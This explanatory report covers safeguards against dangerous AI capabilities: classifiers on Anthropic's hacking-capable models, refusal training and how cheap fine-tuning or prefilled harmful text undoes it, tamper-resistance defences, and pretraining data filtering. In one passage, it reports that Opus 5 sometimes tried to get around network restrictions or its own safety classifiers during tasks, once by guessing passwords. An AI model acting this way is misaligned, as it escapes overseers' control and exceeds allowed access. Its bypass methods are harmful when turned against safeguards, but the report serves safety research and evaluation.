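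This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the controls lifted. But comparison with other models is the right test of how much harm a jailbreak can do, because a jailbreak adds little if an attacker can get the same help from a weaker model that anyone can use. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for this judgement. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could discover them.

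Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

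The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which makes the product less useful. Anthropic says the technique that led to the classifier and to a suspension of almost three weeks gave attackers nothing new.

### Access for defenders

Anthropic relaxed the rules a little when it released Opus 5 in July. Opus 5 has nearly the same hacking classifiers as Fable 5, but anyone can use it to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. The reasoning is that defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Mowshowitz observes that this favours companies that don't publish their source code, since outsiders can't use Opus 5 to look for flaws in their products.

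Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic started with Opus 4.7, to have some of the blocks lifted. Approved users of Opus 5 can investigate and verify flaws, and companies can get permission to test networks by attacking them. But defenders have to apply before they need the help. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face, according to the reports he had seen, relied on the ordinary commercial version of Claude to respond to an incident.

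Access to the strongest models has widened more slowly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it was planning a standard way for vetted users to get the model but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept releasing each new model of this class in two forms, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and then, in November, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that the 5.1 models matched or beat Mythos 5 at hacking, and that Mythos 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on almost every hacking test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can get the latest version through its verification programmes, and that security teams can apply for advanced hacking functions on Mythos 5.1 and on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

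Axios reports that OpenAI took a similar approach to releasing its models with strong hacking ability. Its Daybreak Blue programme does for Astra roughly what the Cyber Verification Program does for Claude. For users outside these programmes, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, while Anthropic passes blocked requests to a weaker model. Harmless users who trigger Anthropic's classifier by accident therefore usually still get a reasonable answer, but the weaker model needs good safeguards of its own.

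### Why block the ability instead of removing it?

Anthropic left the hacking ability in the weights mainly because defenders such as the Glasswing partners use it and need to work quickly. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, so defenders may have very little time to install a fix before someone attacks. If Anthropic had removed the ability from the weights, it would have needed to train a second model for defenders.

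Removing hacking ability might also make the model worse at programming. Anthropic left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, and the model still learned to find flaws about as often as Mythos 5. To prevent that, the company would probably have had to remove some of the skills that make the model good at reading and repairing code. The ability to write exploits may be easier to separate. Nobody has shown how much programming ability would be lost, because Anthropic has not published a comparison of the same model with and without hacking ability. Opus 4.7 became better at software engineering despite the attempt to weaken its hacking ability, but that attempt may have had little effect.

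Classifiers are also easier to change than what a model knows, which can take a new training run to alter. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon report, and relaxed its rules for Opus 5 soon afterwards.

However, a blocked ability is still available to anyone who gets past the block, and Anthropic expects people to keep trying because a model this capable is valuable to criminals. An attacker who fully bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 would have Mythos 5. Opus 5 also has safeguards, but Anthropic left out security training as well, so an attacker who fully bypassed them would have a model that writes far fewer working exploits than Mythos 5. Leaving out security training can therefore be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the ability.

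Blocking is also less effective against what a model might do on its own initiative. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model occasionally tried to get around network restrictions or the safety classifiers themselves to finish a task. An unfinished version that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored. Guessing passwords takes little skill, but a model that can write exploits has more ways to get past such an obstacle.

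Theft is the other weak point, since anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would have the model without its classifiers.

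## Refusal training: the safety-gap study of Llama and Qwen models

Unlike a classifier, refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. This makes it the usual safeguard for open-weight models. In July 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a study of how much dangerous ability Llama and Qwen models trained to refuse harmful requests still had.

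### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pre-trained answers most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 such requests to the base versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and an automated judge rated 69% and 85% of the answers harmful, respectively. For the versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse, the figures were 0% and 2%.

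Developers usually start with examples. They pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to predict each refusal token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text. If *x* is the request and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the tokens of the refusal, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *x*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

which falls as the model gives the refusal a higher probability.

The next stage relies on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores the answers that the first one writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, here a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *h*, and reduces

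loss = −log σ( β [ log *p*(*r*|*x*)/*p*₀(*r*|*x*) − log *p*(*h*|*x*)/*p*₀(*h*|*x*) ] )

where *p*₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability relative to the harmful answer.

Both formulas depend only on the probabilities of answers, so a model that could explain a dangerous procedure can do as well in training as one that knows nothing about it, provided both refuse. Learning to begin with "I cannot" is a much smaller change than forgetting the subject, though forgetting could in principle also make the harmful answer less likely.

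### Measuring what the refusals cover

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them. Ideally, they would have graded answers to realistic dangerous questions, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore used an estimate:

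effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance rate

The study measures accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, out of four, as its answer, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused.

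The researchers measured the compliance rate using openly dangerous requests that a language model generated, with 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. An automated grader judged whether each answer complied.

The researchers tested five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They then removed the refusals and tested the models again. The table gives the biology results for brief retraining on harmful examples. Its fifth and sixth columns show effective dangerous capability.

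| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without | Capability with safeguards | Capability without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
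| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

(Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two columns before them.)

With its safeguards, the largest Llama model answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After the retraining, it still answered 85% correctly but complied with 80% of the requests, which raised its effective dangerous capability to 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The gap between the two is 0.65. The same calculation gives gaps of 0.59 for chemistry and 0.51 for cybersecurity.

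Accuracy hardly changed in any model except the smallest Qwen, where it fell to 45%. So the refusal training had left the knowledge in place, and the retraining had only removed the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier research that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The removal ratio is therefore close to zero, unless teaching the dangerous knowledge from scratch would cost almost as little.

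### Why the gap grows with size

The smallest and largest Llama models refused about equally well, but the largest model's gap was twice as large. Suppose both had complied with 3% of dangerous requests before the retraining and 80% afterwards. Each model's gap would be 0.77 times its accuracy, which is 0.44 for the small model and 0.65 for the large one. That difference would come entirely from the large model's higher accuracy. The small model's actual gap was only 0.32 because it complied with fewer than 80% of the requests after the retraining.

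In the Qwen family, much of the gap's growth came instead from better refusals. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, capability without safeguards rose by 0.25, while capability with safeguards fell by 0.34 because the larger model refused far more often. A developer could eliminate the gap by never training the model to refuse, but that would not make anyone safer. For an open-weight model, capability without safeguards is the more useful figure, and the gap mainly indicates how misleading it would be to test only the released version.

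Even that figure depends on how well the testers remove the safeguards. A second technique, which involves no training, raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with biological requests to 98%, compared with 73% after the retraining. The researchers could not make it work on the 405-billion model, so 0.68 may be too low. The second technique also did little damage to ordinary answers. The retraining cut the 8-billion model's score on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, though it cut the largest Llama's score by only 5 points.

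People can also weaken refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the models on 1,000 harmless answers, many of which were refusals, and the largest Llama's compliance with biological requests still rose from 3% to 77%. A company that adapts an open model to its own business could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, then offer the adapted model to the public.

The estimate is rough. A model that had no relevant knowledge and refused nothing would still score 0.25, because random answers to the multiple-choice questions would be right 25% of the time. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous open-ended requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions. If it is less accurate on the dangerous requests, the estimate is too high. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of the study, adds that the data sets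 were deliberately small and that broader ones might give different results.

The change in a model's results after its safeguards are removed is more reliable than the absolute numbers, but few developers publish this comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

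### Refusals that rest on a few words

Refusals are easy to undo partly because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the version without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. That version could already continue a refusal, so safety training needed only to supply the opening.

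The researchers also compared the trained and untrained models' predictions at each point in a harmful answer. The predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once several tokens of a harmful answer were in place, the trained models' chance of producing harmful content rose from near zero to more than 50%.

This is partly because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training makes the first token of a harmful answer 1,000 times less likely, the whole answer becomes 1,000 times less likely, even if the model would continue it exactly as before. Training on example refusals doesn't correct this, because people rarely write an answer that starts out harmful and then stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't either, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings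 that would lower its reward.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the training signal. When a model learns from an example, the signal for each token is roughly proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If, before training, a model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.9, the signal is about ten times as strong for the opening. Their proof assumes that the later probabilities approach 1, but in the two Llama models they measured, these probabilities rose sharply and then levelled off at about 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker in practice than in the proof. They also found that models could switch to a harmful answer well after a proper refusal had begun, so protecting more of the opening would not be enough.

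Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested several open model families, including gpt-oss. These models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but refused less than 10% of the time when their response already began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% at 100 tokens.

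### Attempts to make refusals reach deeper

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Zhang and colleagues later retested this on Gemma 2, with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already written. The model trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never did.

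Other researchers have changed the order or form of the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged version of preference training that suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

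Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusals to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three goals.

Zhang and colleagues' own solution does not change the model's weights. A small detector checks the model's internal state at intervals while the model writes. That state very reliably distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, even when the model keeps writing. The detector stopped nearly all harmful answers at every length tested, but like Anthropic's probes, it is not part of the weights.

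### Attempts to make refusals survive retraining

Other researchers have tried to protect the weights themselves. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen such defences. Most try to stop retraining from making the model harmful. The rest let the model become harmful but try to make its general ability collapse at the same time, so that it is useless to the attacker.

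Zloczower and colleagues built six of the defences into four open models and retrained each defended model at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. They retrained the models for longer than most earlier tests had. Every run left the model more harmful than it was at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

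One defence, VAA, worked on one model, Zephyr-7B. The defended model's harmfulness score never rose above 0.07, but its general ability score started at 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the undefended version. On another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but general ability fell by almost half, which made the model less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, with one set of harmful examples, so the individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

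They say this happens because the developer has to choose a defence before release and train it against a limited imitation of an attack. The attacker then sees the finished model and can train for longer than the developer planned for.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, reached a similar conclusion by trying many settings for each attack. They tested 21 open models, five of them with special defences, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. At least one attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. The best defence, TAR, lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to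 thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

Some defences fail without retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, retested TAR and the self-destructing defence SEAM, and raised the share of harmful answers from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. They conclude that both defences suppress harmful answers but leave the knowledge from pre-training in the model.

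A more recent defence, PATCHER, trains the model against much longer simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that after hostile retraining, a small Qwen model with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in one test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The advantage shrank when the attacker's examples were unlike those the developer had prepared for, to 71% with PATCHER and 76% without it. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Neither of the two large retests included PATCHER.

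### What refusal training does achieve

Users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights, so refusals are much harder to undo. Refusals stop people who simply ask for something dangerous. In biology, the largest Llama refused such requests 97% of the time. Refusals also leave fewer harmful requests for other safeguards to catch. If refusals stop 97% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 90% of the rest, 0.3% get through. The real figure is likely to be higher, because wording that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other.

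The protection is weaker where a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. The paper that gives the $200 figure cites researchers who removed a closed model's refusals through its developer's fine-tuning service. The developer can respond by screening the training data or closing the service. On an open-weight model, refusals still deter someone who downloads the standard version and asks it directly, but not someone who can spend a few hundred dollars on retraining or find an already modified copy.

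## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Data filtering is meant to avoid the main weakness of refusal training by keeping the model from learning the dangerous material. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to train a model from scratch at least twice, with and without the dangerous documents.

In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models on filtered text, then tried to teach them the material the filter had removed.

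### Filtering 400 million documents

The researchers chose to remove the biology behind the WMDP questions, the same stand-in for hazardous knowledge that FAR.AI used in its safety-gap study. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiment, explains that a harmless stand-in let the researchers be fairly open about their data and results. They still did not release the filtered-out documents.

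The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as relevant, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers. On a test set, this stage caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

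The second stage is a classifier, a much smaller language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It selects which of the flagged documents to remove. Most documents never reach this stage, which saves compute.

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from some 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion included many more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. The researchers compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered versions:

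- The "strong" filter used only the list of terms and removed everything it flagged. This was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last.
- The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers filled the gap with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the model still saw about as much science.

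Running both filtering stages on all the text took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. Including the work of building the filter, filtering used 0.83% as much computation as training one model, which took about 15,600 chip-hours. The researchers' computing contract for all the training runs came to $476,000.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's multiple-choice format makes models look more knowledgeable than they are. Always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Three other language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, which left 868. They also made a harder version that hides the options. The model rates how likely each possible answer is, one at a time, and the researchers count the one it rates most likely as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on either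 version.

| Model | Multiple choice, without the guessable questions | Options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because general biology knowledge and clues in the options still helped. To check whether the filtered models were simply less used to multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 percentage points, so the gap remained.

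Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability. The higher average score with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so it is no reason to think filtering makes models better.

The unfiltered model scored only 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text. The experiment therefore shows that filtering training data can keep a weak model from learning a modest amount of specialised knowledge.

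### Trying to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any retraining, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden.

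The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 24,453 papers about the removed subject, going through the collection twice. The two passes covered 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The longest attack in the ten earlier papers they compared was 3,000 steps. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice training a small add-on instead, which takes less computation.

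Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining on dangerous material as circuit breaking and other post-training safeguards, which tend to fail within a few hundred steps. When the researchers retrained the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions didn't change. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

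A later experiment found a much smaller advantage for this kind of filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much retraining each model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much retraining as one that had learned the material and then gone through RMU, a leading unlearning method. Removing medical words and phrases instead of whole documents worked much better, requiring 13 times as much retraining as RMU. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so their results don't conflict, but the tenfold advantage in Deep Ignorance may not carry over to other subjects.

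### Does this count as removal?

Filtering does very well on the removal ratio. A filtered model is about as close as researchers can get to one that never had the ability, so its ratio should be near 1, apart from anything it learned from documents the filter missed. Circuit breaking has a ratio below 0.1 because it failed more than ten times as quickly as filtering.

But teaching the subject from scratch is also cheap, so reversing the filtering can cost an attacker less than $100 even when it has removed almost all of the knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the lost performance. They calculate that one such run would need about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or $50 of computing.

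The attacker also needs suitable text, which may be the larger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That may overstate the difficulty, because much of the WMDP money paid for writing questions, and the retraining text consisted of published papers. But dangerous instructions are presumably harder to find than papers on a harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

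Filtering therefore changes who can misuse an open-weight model. A person who downloads the model and asks it questions gets little dangerous knowledge, even after removing its refusals, but someone with the right documents and basic machine learning skills can train it on the subject in an afternoon.

### Information supplied after training

An attacker who has the right document may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers about the removed subject. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. They lacked specific facts but could still draw conclusions from a scientific text.

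Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject even when the model is given the text. Models with both safeguards also resisted other attacks better than models with either one alone, including attacks that put worked examples in the prompt. But nothing the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text, because retraining disables the circuit breaking and the text provides the facts that filtering removed.

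How much this matters depends on how people find the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could search directly for anything a search tool can find, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single fact on a public web page, but less convincing for an agent that can read hundreds of papers and work out which ones matter, since that is a large part of what an expert would contribute. Each model in the test received the right summary, so the test did not measure whether a model untrained on a subject could work out what to look for.

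The same weakness can be useful in a closed model. A developer could train one filtered model and let only vetted scientists connect it to a database of the missing material. This restriction wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone can connect it to any database.

The researchers also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with incorrect biology and mixed the altered versions into the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one measure, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

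### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published its own trial the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching the names of dangerous substances to prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document.

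The researchers had no labelled documents to test the detectors on, so they used language models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best detector, with an F1 score of 0.96. (The F1 score combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used the small model, either alone or with a second check.

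Having Sonnet check the documents that the small model had flagged improved detection on artificial test documents, but filtering the training data this way slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues think the test documents were too unlike real web pages. They chose to use the small model alone.

With this filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were too erratic to show a clear effect.

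The drop was real but small, and two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also scored so close to chance that the test could detect only a small part of what a stronger model might learn. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic safety filtering, but outsiders know little about it. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' public statements and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, and whether the filtering had worked. OpenAI, for instance, says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss.

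Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). She attributed their secrecy about pre-training to competition and worries about copyright.

When a company says it filters its data for safety, it may also mean that it removes something other than dangerous knowledge. The developers of Beam, a recent model, removed sexual content, duplicates and personal information from its training data, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Such filtering protects people's privacy, but it would not stop a model from learning about pathogens.

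### Will larger models work out what is missing?

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading ones. A larger model may be able to infer the missing facts from related material, or learn them from the few documents the filter misses. If so, filtering would stop working for the largest models, where it matters most.

So far, filtering has worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, removing medical documents was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 30, and removing individual words and phrases was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of more than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models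 scored close to chance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters, using real dual-use material that included virology papers. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, and they recovered less of the difference after a small amount of retraining. The retraining used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in Deep Ignorance, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would restore part of the knowledge.

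Maiwald and colleagues extended the test to protein models, which learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one prediction task, the filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. The larger filtered models had therefore learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones, though much less than they would have learned from viral proteins directly. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but still less than $80 for the largest.

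These comparisons are all with an unfiltered model of the same size, but an attacker cares about what the model can do in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues point out that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects by that measure. California's law begins to apply to models at 10²⁶ training operations. By a rough calculation, if removing documents cut such a model's effective training on a subject by a factor of 30, it would still know the subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than Google used for PaLM. A factor of 7,000 would lower the equivalent to 1.4 × 10²² operations, less than half of what was used to train each Deep Ignorance model. The factors might be larger for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, since they have grown with scale so far, but nobody has measured them at that size.

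Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that the filter missed or that the model finds with a search tool. They add that filtering could still help in that case, because a model that has to reason its way to an answer gives a monitoring system more text to check.

Missed examples are already a problem in small models. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of their data and found that even a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks doubtful, but this also removes more harmless text.

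### The cost to useful biology

The Deep Ignorance list includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "bioinformatics". The strong filter removed every document that mentioned any two terms on the list from the training data. In the first phase alone, it removed about 35 million documents, many of which must have been about ordinary medicine and biology.

The tests found little damage, but they were mainly common-sense questions and school or college exams, which were not designed to find it. A model could pass a college biology exam and still be of little use to someone developing a vaccine. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology when they removed medicine from the training data, but none in other sciences. Researchers whose work is closest to the removed subject would notice such losses most.

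Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but still answer others. The model trained without medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. But the model trained with only the medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals.

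Several groups have looked for ways to keep the knowledge available to those who need it. Roland and colleagues add a small module to a model for each sensitive subject, and train the model so that most of what it learns about a subject ends up in that subject's module. Deleting the virology module then has about the same effect as leaving virology out of the training data. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, whereas ordinary filtering would need a separate run for each version.

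When the researchers left half of the data unlabelled, deleting a module removed more knowledge than filtering did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method, tested on Wikipedia, also had an advantage over filtering. It removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than either a filter that dropped only biology articles or one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

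For an open-weight model, the developer would publish the version without the sensitive modules and keep the rest private. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work by Roland and colleagues, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" by comparison. But Anthropic has not used the modules in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

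Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training data. The details of a particular virus are an example, because a model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers can't deduce their experimental results by general reasoning.

Filtering training data works badly on tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that another research group had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. It resisted harmful retraining only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these tendencies require no precise information, so no particular set of documents is responsible for them.

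Hacking requires both knowledge and skill. An intruder needs some specific facts, such as how a certain defence works and which tricks have defeated it before, and a filter could remove many of the documents that contain them. But the skill of finding flaws comes largely from ordinary programming, and bug reports, code reviews and textbooks all teach it. Filtering out all such material would leave a model unable to program.

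The underlying difficulty, according to Rathi and Radford, is that their classifier identifies text *about* a subject, while a developer wants to remove text that makes a model *better at* it. The two overlap enough in medicine for the filter to work, but they may overlap much less in hacking, because a model can learn the same lesson about computer memory from a discussion of why a video game crashes as from an article on breaking into a server.

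Models also gain skills through reinforcement learning, which document filters don't affect, so a developer would have to leave out training tasks as well as documents. Anthropic says it left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the model still became good at finding security flaws.

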